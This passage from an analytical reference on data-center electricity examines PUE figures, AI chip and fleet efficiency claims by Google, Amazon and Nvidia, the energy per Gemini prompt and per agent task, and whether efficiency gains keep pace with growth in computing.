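AWS had a PUE of 1.14 in 2025, which Amazon compares with averages of 1.25 for public cloud companies and 1.63 for companies' own data centers. Amazon calls its PUE "nearly 9% better" than the cloud average, while Brandt says that Google's data centers use 83% less overhead energy than Uptime's industry average. These percentages differ mostly because Amazon compares total electricity and Google compares only the overhead. Google is 29% better than the Uptime average by Amazon's method, and AWS uses 44% less overhead energy than the average cloud company by Google's method.

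Neither company has much overhead left to remove. The table shows the most each could save and how long growth of 37% a year, Google's rate in 2025, would take to cancel that saving.

| PUE | Overhead as a share of all electricity | Growth that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (Google) | 8% | 3.3 months |
| 1.14 (AWS) | 12% | 5 months |
| 1.54 (Uptime average) | 35% | 16 months |

No data center can reach a PUE of 1.0, so the real savings would be smaller. Google's PUE fell from 1.10 to 1.09 in 2024, saving roughly 0.3 TWh, while its data centers' electricity use rose by about 6.5 TWh. The savings estimate is uncertain because Google rounds its PUE to two decimal places, so the true drop could have been anything from almost zero to almost 0.02.

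Some of Google's best cooling improvements came before 2020. In 2014 it began using machine learning to adjust its cooling, and it later let the software control the equipment directly. Google's *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever*, a post from early 2020, reports average energy savings of around 30% from this. The 1.10 figure therefore already includes those savings.

The main change in cooling since then is the move from air to liquid. AI chips give off so much heat in such a small space that air has trouble carrying it away, so operators run liquid through plates attached to the chips. AWS is installing these systems in new and existing data centers. Amazon says they cut the energy used by cooling machinery by up to 50% during peak cooling. At a PUE of 1.14, halving all the overhead would save about 6% of a site's electricity, and the actual saving over a year would be smaller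 because peak cooling lasts only part of it.

PUE can understate the benefit of liquid cooling, because fans inside a server count as computing equipment. Suppose a site uses 14 million kWh for overhead and 100 million for computing equipment, including 4 million for server fans. If liquid cooling makes the fans unnecessary and leaves the overhead unchanged, the site's electricity use falls from 114 million kWh to 110 million, but its PUE rises from 1.14 to 1.15.

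### Why AI chips do more with each joule

Engineers measure a chip's efficiency in operations per second per watt, which is the same as operations per joule because a watt is one joule per second. Accelerators are more efficient than ordinary processors for several reasons, and successive accelerators have improved for the same reasons.

Smaller transistors need less electric charge to switch on and off, so each step of a calculation takes less energy. Shrinking transistors was once the main source of progress for every kind of chip, but it now helps less with each generation because the voltage transistors need has almost stopped falling.

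Specialized circuits skip work that an ordinary processor has to do. To multiply two numbers, an ordinary processor has to fetch an instruction, decode it, find the numbers and store the result, and these steps take far more energy than the multiplication. AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers in a fixed pattern. Google's TPU has a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbors, so one instruction can set off thousands of multiplications. Such a grid is of little use for a payroll system or a web server.

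Moving data is the next large use of energy. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. Chip makers therefore place stacks of memory beside the processor in the same package, and design software to reuse each number as often as possible before fetching another.

Lower precision reduces the energy needed to move data and to do arithmetic. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and it usually works almost as well if the computer rounds them. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data to be moved. It also shrinks the circuit that multiplies the numbers by more than half, because the circuit's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Chips that support both formats typically have a top speed at least twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

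The gain in practice is often smaller. Google tested lower precision by training a standard benchmark version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on its TPU v5e chip. According to the notes to Google's *2024 Environmental Report* (2024), each training step took 11,798 milliseconds with 16-bit numbers and 8,431 when the chip could also use 8-bit ones, which is about 40% faster. Parts of the calculation still needed the longer numbers, and some of the time goes to moving data between chips. Google calls this a gain in training efficiency, although it measured only time. If the chips drew the same power in both runs, the energy for each step fell by 29%.

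### What the chip makers' figures compare

Google says that Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as the first TPU it offered to cloud customers, in 2018. That would be an improvement of about 63% a year for seven years. Brandt (2025), in *Read Google’s 10th annual Environmental Report*, describes this as "using nearly 30 times less energy". A footnote explains that Google divided each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by its thermal design power, the amount of heat that its cooling system must be able to remove. The comparison is therefore per operation, not per chip, and a whole Ironwood chip may well use more electricity than the old one.

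This comparison overstates the improvement because it uses Ironwood's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, while the 2018 chip was built for 16-bit numbers and gains nothing from shorter ones. If the switch to 8 bits doubled Ironwood's peak speed, the improvement at equal precision is about 15-fold, or 47% a year, which is still very fast. The ratio also leaves out the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, and neither chip runs at its peak speed for long.

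Google has published several other comparisons between its chips:

| Comparison | Gain | What Google compares |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 and TPU v3 | 2.7 times | Energy efficiency, from a conference paper |
| Trillium (sixth generation) and TPU v5e | 1.67 times | Energy efficiency, from internal data |
| Trillium and the 2018 TPU | 14 times | Computing per watt |
| Ironwood and Trillium | 2 times | Performance per watt |
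| Trillium and TPU v4 | 3 times | Emissions per operation actually used |
| Ironwood and TPU v5p | 3.7 times | Emissions per operation actually used |

The last two rows come closest to measuring the work chips actually do. They use Google's compute carbon intensity, which is the greenhouse gases emitted over a chip's life, including its manufacture, divided by the number of operations it actually carries out. For Ironwood, Google used a month of power readings from machines across its entire TPU fleet. The calculation covers the chips, the host server and electricity for cooling, but not network equipment, according to Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*. Google used the same carbon intensity of electricity for every generation, so a cleaner grid cannot explain the improvement.

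Google found a threefold improvement by this measure over the four years up to Trillium, or about 32% a year, which is half the yearly rate in the 30-fold claim. Ironwood then achieved a 3.7-fold gain over a chip only about two years older. Part of that gain may again come from precision, because the published definition counts floating-point operations without fixing the number of bits in each. If Ironwood does more of its work in 8-bit numbers, it carries out more operations without necessarily training a larger model or answering more questions.

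Nvidia's figures vary even more. Google cites two for Blackwell, the GPU generation Nvidia announced in 2024. According to these figures, Blackwell trains large models using 75% less power than older GPUs and is 25 times as energy-efficient as the H100, the leading GPU of the previous generation.

The 75% figure is based on an estimate that training a very large model takes 4 MW of power with Blackwell and 15 MW with older chips. If both training runs take equally long, Blackwell uses 3.75 times less energy. The much larger 25-fold claim probably describes a favorable case, in which the chips answer requests with a very large model and Blackwell uses lower-precision numbers than the H100. An operator replacing H100s would be unwise to expect the 96% cut in electricity for the same work that it implies. The training comparison is a better guide, though it is also Nvidia's own estimate.

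Amazon says its latest accelerator, Trainium3, does four times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor and generates more than five times as many tokens per megawatt (tokens are the pieces of words that a language model writes one after another). It also says that users wait no longer for replies. This matters because an operator can almost always get more tokens from a chip by making it serve more people at once, but each person then gets slower answers.

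A token count is a better measure than peak speed because it is closer to what customers pay for. The two can also grow at different rates, since generating text one token at a time requires the chip to read much of the model from memory repeatedly, and faster memory can therefore raise the number of tokens more than faster arithmetic would. Amazon does not say which model it ran or what precision it used, so no one outside the company can repeat the comparison. Amazon and Google may also have measured different things, so Trainium3's fourfold gain does not prove that Amazon's chips are improving faster than Google's, whose latest generation doubled performance per watt.

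Ordinary processors are also improving. Google says that cloud servers with Axion, a processor it designed for its data centers, are up to 60% more energy-efficient than comparable servers with x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. That figure is a maximum, so the typical gain is lower. Such gains still matter a good deal because most servers have no accelerator.

### From new chips to the whole fleet

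A new chip makes a company's computing more efficient only as the company installs it, and older machines stay in use for years. Suppose new servers become 40% more efficient every year and last five years, and a company buys the same capacity, measured in watts, each year. Its fleet does only 57% as much computing per kWh as its newest servers. If the company instead doubles its purchases every year, most of its machines are nearly new and the figure rises to 80%. Rapid expansion therefore raises a company's average efficiency and also increases its total electricity use.

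Google is unusual in publishing an efficiency figure for its whole fleet of data centers. For most of the past decade, it has compared how much computing they do per unit of electricity with how much they did five years earlier.

| Latest year covered | Computing per unit of electricity, compared with five years earlier | Average yearly gain | What Google says it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | over 3.5 times | 28% | Not stated |
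| 2019 or early 2020 | about 7 times | 48% | Not stated |
| 2020 | about 6 times | 43% | Not stated |
| 2021 | about 5 times | 38% | Not stated |
| 2022 | about 3 times | 25% | Ordinary processors only |
| 2023 | nearly 4 times | 32% | Ordinary processors only |
| 2024 | over 6 times | 43% | No limit stated |

The first figure comes from *Data centers get fit on efficiency* (Hölzle, 2016), and the 2021 figure comes from Google's performance highlights for that year. Brandt's summary of the company's results includes no comparable figure for 2025.

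Efficiency gains appear to have slowed sharply until 2022 and then recovered. Some of this change is real, but some may come from the five-year period used to measure it. The sevenfold figure covers a period that began around 2015, and each later figure leaves out more of the early years. If those years brought unusually large gains, the five-year figure would fall even while efficiency kept rising.

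Google also changed what it counts. According to the notes to its *2023 Environmental Report* (2023), the threefold figure covers only central processing units (CPUs), the ordinary processors in servers. The fourfold figure for 2023 has the same limit. Vahdat and colleagues describe the 2024 figure as a "platform-neutral measurement" for 2019 to 2024 and do not mention CPUs, and Google attributes much of the gain to accelerators.

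The change in scope must explain much of the rise from 4 to 6. The five years to 2023 and the five years to 2024 both include growth from 2020 to 2023, and differ only in that the first includes 2019 and the second includes 2024. To get from 4 to 6 on the same measure, the growth factor for 2024 would have to be 1.5 times the one for 2019. A 30% efficiency gain in 2019, for example, would require a 95% gain in 2024, which is very unlikely in a fleet where many machines were several years old.

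The figures for 2022 and 2023 are the best evidence for ordinary computing. They suggest that Google's CPUs did 25 to 32% more work per unit of electricity each year, about the same as the 25% a year that Masanet and colleagues' results imply for all data centers in the 2010s. The 2024 figure is harder to interpret because it also covers AI, which runs on very different machines.

Alder Cloud, the invented company from the start of this reference, shows why. In its first year it has only ordinary servers, which do one unit of computing per kWh. Five years later, its ordinary servers do 2.5 units per kWh and use 70% of its electricity. Accelerators use the other 30% and do 15 units per kWh. The average is 6.25 units per kWh, so the company can truthfully report doing over six times as much computing per kWh as in its first year. A customer who still runs the same database on the ordinary servers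 gets only 2.5 times as much.

The average also depends on how a company converts AI arithmetic into units of computing. If Alder Cloud counted each 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, its accelerators might be rated at 30 units per kWh instead of 15, and the fleet's gain would rise from 6.25 times to 10.75 times with no change in the machines. "Platform-neutral" implies that Google has a common scale for different kinds of chip, but it has not published the scale. It also hasn't explained whether it counts the work its machines did or the work they could have done, which could matter a great deal if accelerators are idle for much of the day. Nor has it said whether the electricity includes cooling, though this hardly matters because Google's PUE has changed so little.

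Another comparison published by Google suggests slower progress, though only relative to other companies. In 2020 Google described its data centers as twice as energy-efficient as a typical company-run data center, and for 2023 Gomes and Brandt put the ratio at 1.8. The fall may be partly due to rounding, but it would also be expected if other companies are buying better servers and closing their worst server rooms. Google's lower PUE alone would give a ratio of about 1.4 against the Uptime average, so its servers and how it uses them contribute less to its advantage than its buildings do.

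### Utilization

Operators can also get more from existing machines by keeping them busier. For ordinary servers, virtualization had brought most of this gain at hyperscale sites by 2020. If an idle server draws 40% of its maximum power, raising utilization from 15% to 50% cuts the electricity needed for the same work by 57%, but going from 50% to 65% cuts it by only 13%.

Cloud companies now have to find smaller savings. For example, some of a server's processors may sit idle because it has no memory left for another job. Google used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, to find a better way to assign jobs to servers. Google says the new method recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide. The gain is continuing and inexpensive, but at Google's 2025 growth rate, its electricity use rises by 0.7% in about eight days.

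Accelerators have more room for improvement, especially those used for inference, which Smith and colleagues expect to be only 20% utilized by 2030. The table shows what higher utilization would save, using the earlier example of a server that draws 10 kilowatts when busy. Each row covers the same amount of work, equal to that of 100 servers at full utilization. The last two columns use the low and high estimates of idle power.

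| Utilization | Servers needed | Total power if each draws 2 kW when idle | Total power if each draws 5 kW when idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 1,800 kW | 3,000 kW |
| 40% | 250 | 1,300 kW | 1,750 kW |
| 60% | 167 | 1,133 kW | 1,333 kW |
| 80% | 125 | 1,050 kW | 1,125 kW |

Doubling server utilization from 20% to 40% would cut electricity use by 28 to 42%, far more than Google could save by removing all its remaining overhead. It would also halve the number of servers and the emissions from making them, regardless of how much power servers draw when idle.

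Accelerators are harder to share than ordinary servers. A large language model can fill the memory of several chips, so a second model often will not fit beside it, and swapping models causes a delay that users will notice. Operators can combine many users' requests into one batch, divide a chip among several small models, or give idle chips work that can wait. Training smaller models and processing large sets of documents, for example, are well suited to the night, when demand is low.

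In 2023 Google tested a system that shifts non-urgent computing to other times and places when the local grid is under strain, according to the company. By early 2026 it had signed agreements with utilities covering 1 GW of such flexible demand, Vahdat and colleagues report, and some of its newer agreements specifically target machine learning. Moving a job to another hour doesn't in itself save electricity, but a company that can delay AI jobs to help the grid can also run them on accelerators that would otherwise sit idle, so it needs to buy fewer.

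Accelerators can have high utilization and still work inefficiently, because a chip counts as busy even when it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Large training runs commonly achieve less than half of the chips' peak speed, so a training server that is 80% utilized may perform well under 40% of the calculations its specifications allow. Waiting chips draw less power than fully loaded ones but much more than chips that are switched off, so faster networks and better software can raise computing per kWh even on servers that are always busy.

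## Energy used per AI task

Answering a simple chatbot question now takes very little electricity, but people increasingly use AI for harder tasks that take hundreds of times as much. Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh, or thousandths of a kWh) for a typical text prompt in May 2025, down from 7.91 Wh a year earlier. In a 2026 test, a coding agent used about 830 Wh on one task.

### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

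In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first measurements of the energy a large company's AI service consumes in everyday use. They recorded the power drawn by all the machines that run Gemini, including those that only sort and route prompts. They then added the data centers' overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts.

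| Part of the system | Energy per median prompt, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh |

Many earlier studies counted only the chips and tested them under ideal conditions. When the Google team did the same, using its most efficient data centers, its estimate fell to 0.10 Wh.

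Other evidence supports the higher figure. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, adjusted 134 published estimates to cover the same equipment. Five independent estimates for ordinary commercial chatbots, including Google's, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. One is the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for ChatGPT without explaining the calculation.

Vahdat and colleagues report energy use of 7.91 Wh and greenhouse gas emissions of 1.43 grams per prompt in May 2024. By May 2025, the energy had fallen 33-fold and the emissions 44-fold.

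| Source of the improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better models | 23 |
| Busier machines | 1.4 |
| **Energy per prompt** | **33** |
| Cleaner electricity, market-based | 1.4 |
| **Emissions from electricity** | **47** |
| **All emissions, including making the hardware** | **44** |

Google attributes the whole energy saving to software and gives no separate factor for new chips. The first two factors multiply to 32, so newer chips can account for almost none of the saving unless Google counted them under one of those factors. Embodied emissions fell 36-fold because each prompt used the machines for less time.

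### Objections to the figure

The median is the most serious problem. Google does not measure each prompt separately. It calculates an average for each model, ranks the models by energy per prompt, and finds the model that handles the middle prompt. That model's average is the "median". A hypothetical service with two models shows how misleading this can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent to a small model (0.2 Wh each) | 45% | 55% |
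| Prompts sent to a large model (3 Wh each) | 55% | 45% |
| Median by Google's method | 3 Wh | 0.2 Wh |
| Mean | 1.74 Wh | 1.46 Wh |

The median falls 15-fold but mean electricity use per prompt falls by only 16%, and neither model has become more efficient. Google has not published the mean or the share of prompts that each model handles, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from a similar shift in which model handles prompts.

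Elsworth and colleagues reply that the mean is a poor guide to a typical user's impact because a few very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, distort it. That defense is fair for estimating the footprint of an ordinary question, but estimating Gemini's total electricity use requires multiplying the number of prompts by the mean.

Google's starting point of 7.91 Wh in 2024 was also high. It is more than twice the 3 Wh that an early study estimated for ChatGPT in 2023, and later researchers consider even that estimate much too high. Part of Google's gain may therefore come from fixing an unusually inefficient service. If so, other companies could not expect the same improvement.

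Google's emissions figures use the market-based method. The location-based method raises the estimate for a prompt in May 2025 from 0.03 to about 0.09 grams of emissions, but it changes the estimated fall over the year much less, from 44-fold to 35-fold.

The study also leaves out training, which Google says it will measure in future work. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites a report that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 0.31 TWh. If a model that took as much energy to train answered a billion prompts a day for a year, training would add 0.85 Wh to each prompt, 3.5 times the energy Google measured for answering one.

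Finally, the figure covers only text. Ritchie calculates that 10 billion text queries a day, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year. That is about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centers used in 2025. The rest goes to training, images, video, agents and the AI built into search engines, social media and office software, but companies do not publish how much each uses.

Google has not updated its 2025 figure. Its 2026 web page, *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, repeats that figure and notes that energy per prompt may change with new models and user behavior.

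### How software reduces the energy per answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once and then writes its reply one token at a time. Writing the reply usually uses most of the energy in a chat, because the chip has to read the model's parameters (the billions of numbers it learned in training) from memory for every token. Most software improvements save energy by using each read for more tokens or by reducing the amount of data read.

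Batching spreads the energy used to read the model's parameters over many users, because the chip reads them once to generate the next token of every reply in the batch. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Energy is in joules (3,600 joules make 1 Wh).

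| Load on the server | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | about 48 | 29.8 J |
| One new request per second | 401 | 2.96 J |
| 16 new requests per second | 1,494 | 0.92 J |

From the top row to the bottom, the energy per token falls by a factor of 32 with the same model and hardware. (The requests in the top row were math problems and the others were chats, but this makes little difference to the energy per token.)

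Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, contain many groups of parameters but use only a few for each token. Elsworth and colleagues say this can cut calculations and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100. The energy saving is often smaller, because tokens in the same batch may need different groups, so the chip has to read most of the model. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, estimates 0.06 Wh per query for the sparse model Mixtral 8x22B. Its estimate for Llama 3.1 70B, which is not sparse and has about half as many parameters, is 0.09 Wh.

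Distillation produces a smaller model by training it to imitate a larger one. Google makes its Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models this way. A smaller model has fewer parameters to read, and it responds quickly enough that operators can use larger batches without making users wait longer.

Lower precision stores each parameter in fewer bits. Based on Nvidia's tests, Oviedo and colleagues assume that going from 16 bits to 8 lets a server generate 1.7 times as many tokens per second.

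Caching avoids repeated calculations. To write each new token, a model needs intermediate results for all earlier ones. A server that stores these results calculates them only once and can reuse them if the next request starts with the same text. In a long conversation, only the newest message then needs full processing.

Speculative decoding uses a small model to predict the next few tokens and a large one to check them all in a single pass. If the small model predicts four tokens and the first three are right, the large model keeps those three and supplies the fourth itself, producing four tokens while reading its parameters once. Wrong predictions waste some computation, so the method works best on predictable text.

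The savings from these methods do not simply multiply. Speculative decoding, for example, relies on spare computing capacity, which large batches reduce. Google has not said how much each method contributed to its 23-fold gain. Oviedo and colleagues expect improvements that are already in use or nearly ready, including better hardware, to cut energy per query by a further factor of 8 to 20.

### Reasoning, images and video

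Reasoning models use more energy mainly because they generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, which users often don't see. In tests by the AI Energy Score project, reasoning models used an average of 30 times as much energy as models that lacked reasoning or had it switched off (Fortune, 2025). In one extreme case, turning on reasoning in a version of DeepSeek-R1 raised its energy use from 0.05 to 7.6 Wh per prompt on Nvidia H100 GPUs.

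Luo and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Turning on reasoning made Qwen write 75% more tokens on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest, and 21% more on an easier set called MATH-500. The energy per token changed by less than 1%. The increase was small because Qwen already wrote about 6,000 tokens per AIME problem with reasoning off. The extra energy that reasoning uses therefore depends on how much a model would have written without it.

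The table gives measurements for several kinds of task. The first two are ML.ENERGY benchmark results reported in Oviedo and colleagues' comparison. The video result is from Bahi's database, and the others are from Luo and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Hardware | Energy | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, 361 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | Four H100 GPUs | 0.04 Wh | GPUs, batched |
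| Reasoning, 11,287 tokens | DeepSeek-R1 | B200 GPUs | 7.45 Wh | GPUs, batched |
| MATH-500 problem, 1,800 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 15 Wh | Whole server, unbatched |
| AIME problem, 10,506 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 87 Wh | Whole server, unbatched |
| Short video clip | Open model, 13 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 4.3 Wh | Server and building overhead |
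| Coding task by an agent | Qwen3.8-27B | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 830 Wh | Whole server, unbatched |

Test conditions can matter more than model size. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as Qwen, and wrote a slightly longer answer to an AIME problem, yet Qwen used almost 12 times as much electricity. Qwen's GPUs alone used 51 Wh, still seven times DeepSeek-R1's figure. Batching, the B200's faster memory and DeepSeek-R1's sparse design probably explain the remaining difference. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that tests without batching and other common techniques overstate the energy use of commercial services by a factor of 4 to 20.

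In one model of large commercial services, an ordinary query uses 0.31 Wh on H100 GPUs and a long reasoning query uses 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much energy for about 17 times as many tokens.

Evidence on images and video is thinner. Bahi's median is 1.2 Wh for an image, based on three estimates, and 124 Wh for a short video clip. The video estimates range from 4.3 Wh to 944 Wh, partly because the models differ greatly in size and quality. The highest estimate, for a newer version of the open model CogVideoX, doubles the measured GPU energy to account for other energy use. No company has published measurements for a leading commercial video model.

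### Agents

An agent works toward a goal over many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running tests. At each step, the model receives a record of the work so far, so it may process far more text than it generates. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median agent request contained 68,000 tokens of context and produced 247. A typical chat prompt has 750 to 1,050 tokens.

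Caching makes this practical. About 63,000 of the 68,000 tokens came from the cache, so the model processed only 5,000 new ones. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) similarly found that cached text made up 94.8% of the tokens in the coding sessions it examined. But the chip still has to read the stored results from memory, and no provider discloses how much energy that takes.

Bahi's database includes estimates by Simon Couch, an analyst who worked out the energy for each kind of token. Applying them to the median Copilot request gives:

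| Tokens | Energy per million tokens | Energy for this request |
|---|---|---|
| 63,000 from the cache | 39 Wh | 2.5 Wh |
| 5,000 new | 390 Wh | 2.0 Wh |
| 247 written | 1,950 Wh | 0.5 Wh |
| Total | | 4.9 Wh |

Without the cache, the same request would use about 27 Wh. Couch assumes that a cached token takes 10% as much energy as a new one. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who made a similar estimate, considers anything from 1% to 25% possible. At those percentages, the request would use between 2.7 and 8.6 Wh.

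In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, Hausfather questions whether the small figures for chatbot prompts are consistent with AI's large total electricity use. Using his own agent's logs, he estimates that his median prompt used about 150 Wh (range 60 to 290 Wh), roughly 600 times as much as a chatbot query. About 30 requests like the one in the table would use as much as that median prompt. But this is one person's work, and the energy values per token are estimates.

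The measurements by Luo and colleagues avoid that second problem. They gave Qwen 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and measured the whole server's electricity use. At an average power of 1,406 watts, 830 Wh per task corresponds to about 35 minutes of running time. The GPUs drew around 800 watts while the model was generating text and 150 watts while it waited for a program to finish, but the CPUs kept working during those waits. Measuring only the GPUs would have missed 44% of the electricity.

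Using several agents generally increases the energy used per task. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured five kinds of software work done by direct query, one agent, two agents and four agents, and found that energy use generally rose with the complexity of the setup. Estimates based on logs can easily miss this increase. In the sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* studied, the main agent's records included only about a tenth of the tokens its helpers used.

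### How many simple prompts equal one agent task

On the server that Luo and colleagues tested, one coding task used as much electricity as about 330 simple prompts, if the server handled every request alone. The agent wrote about 51,000 tokens at 58.4 joules each, including the energy for reading context and running tools. A 300-token chat answer, at the 29.8 joules per token measured for single requests, would take about 2.5 Wh:

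830 Wh ÷ 2.5 Wh ≈ 330

The agent wrote about 170 times as many tokens as the chat answer, and each took about twice as much energy. Comparing the agent with prompts handled under other conditions gives very different answers:

| Simple prompt | Energy per prompt | Prompts equal to one 830 Wh task |
|---|---|---|
| Same server, one request at a time | 2.5 Wh | 330 |
| Google's median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 3,500 |
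| Same server, fully loaded | 0.077 Wh | 10,800 |

The first row is the fairest comparison because neither task benefits from batching. The last two rows exaggerate the difference because they compare an unbatched agent with batched chat. A commercial service would batch requests from many agents and could serve other users while one agent waits for a test to finish, which would reduce the 830 Wh considerably. Hausfather's ratio of 600, which accounts for commercial conditions but relies on estimates, is the same order of magnitude as 330.

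### Why a fixed task is a poor unit

The IEA reports that energy use per AI task is falling tenfold each year, far faster than chip improvements alone can explain. If chips become 30 to 50% more efficient each year, software and smaller models must account for the remaining gain of roughly sevenfold. A shift to harder tasks can still cancel out these savings.

According to Ritchie, the IEA's figures for GPU energy per task range from 0.05 Wh for generating text with a medium-sized model to about 50 Wh for an agent that reasons and calls the model four to six times. That is a 1,000-fold difference, equivalent to three years of efficiency gains at tenfold per year.

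Suppose someone sends a chatbot 100 simple prompts a day at 1 Wh each. A year later every kind of task takes a tenth as much energy, but 3 of the 100 requests are now agent tasks, each equal to 330 simple prompts:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 100 × 1 Wh = 100 Wh | 97 × 0.1 Wh = 9.7 Wh |
| Agent tasks | none | 3 × 33 Wh = 99 Wh |
| Total for the day | 100 Wh | 108.7 Wh |

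This person uses 9% more electricity even though every task now takes 90% less. Measuring only simple prompts would capture the 90% saving but not the increase, while measuring the average request would capture the increase but not the improvement in software. The average would also treat a one-line answer and a finished piece of software as the same amount of work, even though the agent that wrote the software may have saved its user hundreds of prompts.

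*Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes dividing the energy an AI system uses by the number of goals it achieves. In its tests, the model Mistral Small 24B finished every goal but got only 76% of them right, so counting the failures as results made its energy per success look about a quarter lower than it was. This measure includes the energy wasted on failures, but it can still rise while the software improves if people set harder goals.

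Comparing energy use on a fixed task is still the right way to test whether models and software are becoming more efficient. Explaining total electricity use also requires knowing the mix of tasks, part of which the IEA has to infer. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, Kauf (2026) argues that simple text tasks use so little energy that the scale of investment and projected electricity use implies rapid growth in newer uses such as agents.

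## Has efficiency kept pace? Comparing the two rates of growth

Efficiency has not kept pace with computing at the large cloud companies. Electricity use rises only when computing grows by a larger factor than computing per kWh, and electricity use at Google and Microsoft has risen every year since 2020. At Google, computing per kWh grew more than sixfold from 2019 to 2024 and electricity use grew about 2.6-fold, which implies that computing grew roughly 15-fold.

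### Google from 2019 to 2024

Google's *Environmental Report 2025* (2025) puts the company's electricity use at 32.2 TWh in 2024, but its table starts in 2020, so the 2019 figure has to come from other sources. Axios reports that Google used roughly 3.5 times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2019, which implies about 12.5 TWh in 2019. A chart in Google's *24/7 carbon free energy and energy storage backup at data centers* shows about 12 TWh. The 12.5 TWh estimate also fits Google's emissions data. It implies location-based emissions of about 410 grams per kWh in 2019, compared with 387 in 2020 and 351 in 2024, which is a believable trend for grids that were slowly getting cleaner.

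Electricity use therefore grew by a factor of 2.58. Multiplying by the sixfold gain in computing per kWh gives the growth in computing:

2.58 (electricity) × 6 (computing per kWh) ≈ 15.5 (computing)

| Google, 2019 to 2024 | Growth over five years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 15.5 times | 73% |
| Computing per kWh | 6 times | 43% |
| Electricity | 2.6 times | 21% |

An efficiency gain of 43% a year is much larger than the 25% a year that kept the electricity use of the world's data centers nearly flat in the 2010s. But computing also grew much faster than before, so the larger gain was not enough to keep electricity use flat. At its 2019 efficiency, Google would have needed about 193 TWh to do its 2024 computing, as much as all US data centers used that year.

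Carbon per kWh fell by about 15% from 2019 to 2024, so the same figures imply that Google's location-based emissions grew by a factor of 2.2 (15.5 ÷ 6 × 0.85). Efficiency limited that growth far more than cleaner grids did.

### How sensitive the result is

The efficiency multiple is the weakest input, because Google chose the unit and has not published it. In the table, electricity growth stays at 2.58 times while the efficiency multiple varies.

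| Gain in computing per kWh | Where the multiple comes from | Growth in computing | Computing growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Google's ordinary processors, five years to 2022 | 7.7 times | 51% |
| 4 times | Google's ordinary processors, five years to 2023 | 10.3 times | 60% |
| 6 times | Google's fleet, five years to 2024 | 15.5 times | 73% |
| 7 times | The highest reading of "over six times" | 18.1 times | 78% |

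In every row of the table, computing grew 2.58 times as much as efficiency. A unit of computing that overstates growth inflates both figures by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The shortfall is based on electricity meters and bills, so it could not be wrong by a third, as the 15-fold figure easily could.

The 2019 baseline matters less. If Google used 12 TWh that year, its electricity use grew 2.7-fold and its computing 16-fold. The electricity figure also includes offices, which the efficiency figure does not, but offices accounted for 4 to 5% of electricity use in both 2020 and 2024, so excluding them hardly changes the ratio.

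Efficiency at Google probably fell behind demand for ordinary computing as well as for AI, although company-wide figures don't separate the two. If ordinary computing had used no more electricity in 2024 than all of Google used in 2019, AI would have used the other 19.7 TWh, or 61% of the company's total. Industry-wide estimates put AI's share between a fifth and a third. Google's share may well be higher because it runs so many of its own AI chips, but 61% would be surprising. If AI used a third, everything else used about 21 TWh, 1.7 times Google's entire 2019 consumption.

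### The gap has widened since 2023

Yearly growth in electricity use measures how far efficiency gains fall short of growth in computing. Google's electricity use grew 21% in 2021, 19% in 2022 and 16% in 2023, so efficiency was slowly catching up. Growth then jumped to 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025.

Google has not published a fleet efficiency figure for 2025, so the growth in its computing that year has to be estimated. If computing per kWh rose by 43% again, computing grew by 96% (1.37 × 1.43 = 1.96). If it rose by only 30%, computing grew by 78%, and if it rose by 60%, computing more than doubled. Assuming the 43% rise, Google would have done about 30 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2019, on 3.5 times as much electricity.

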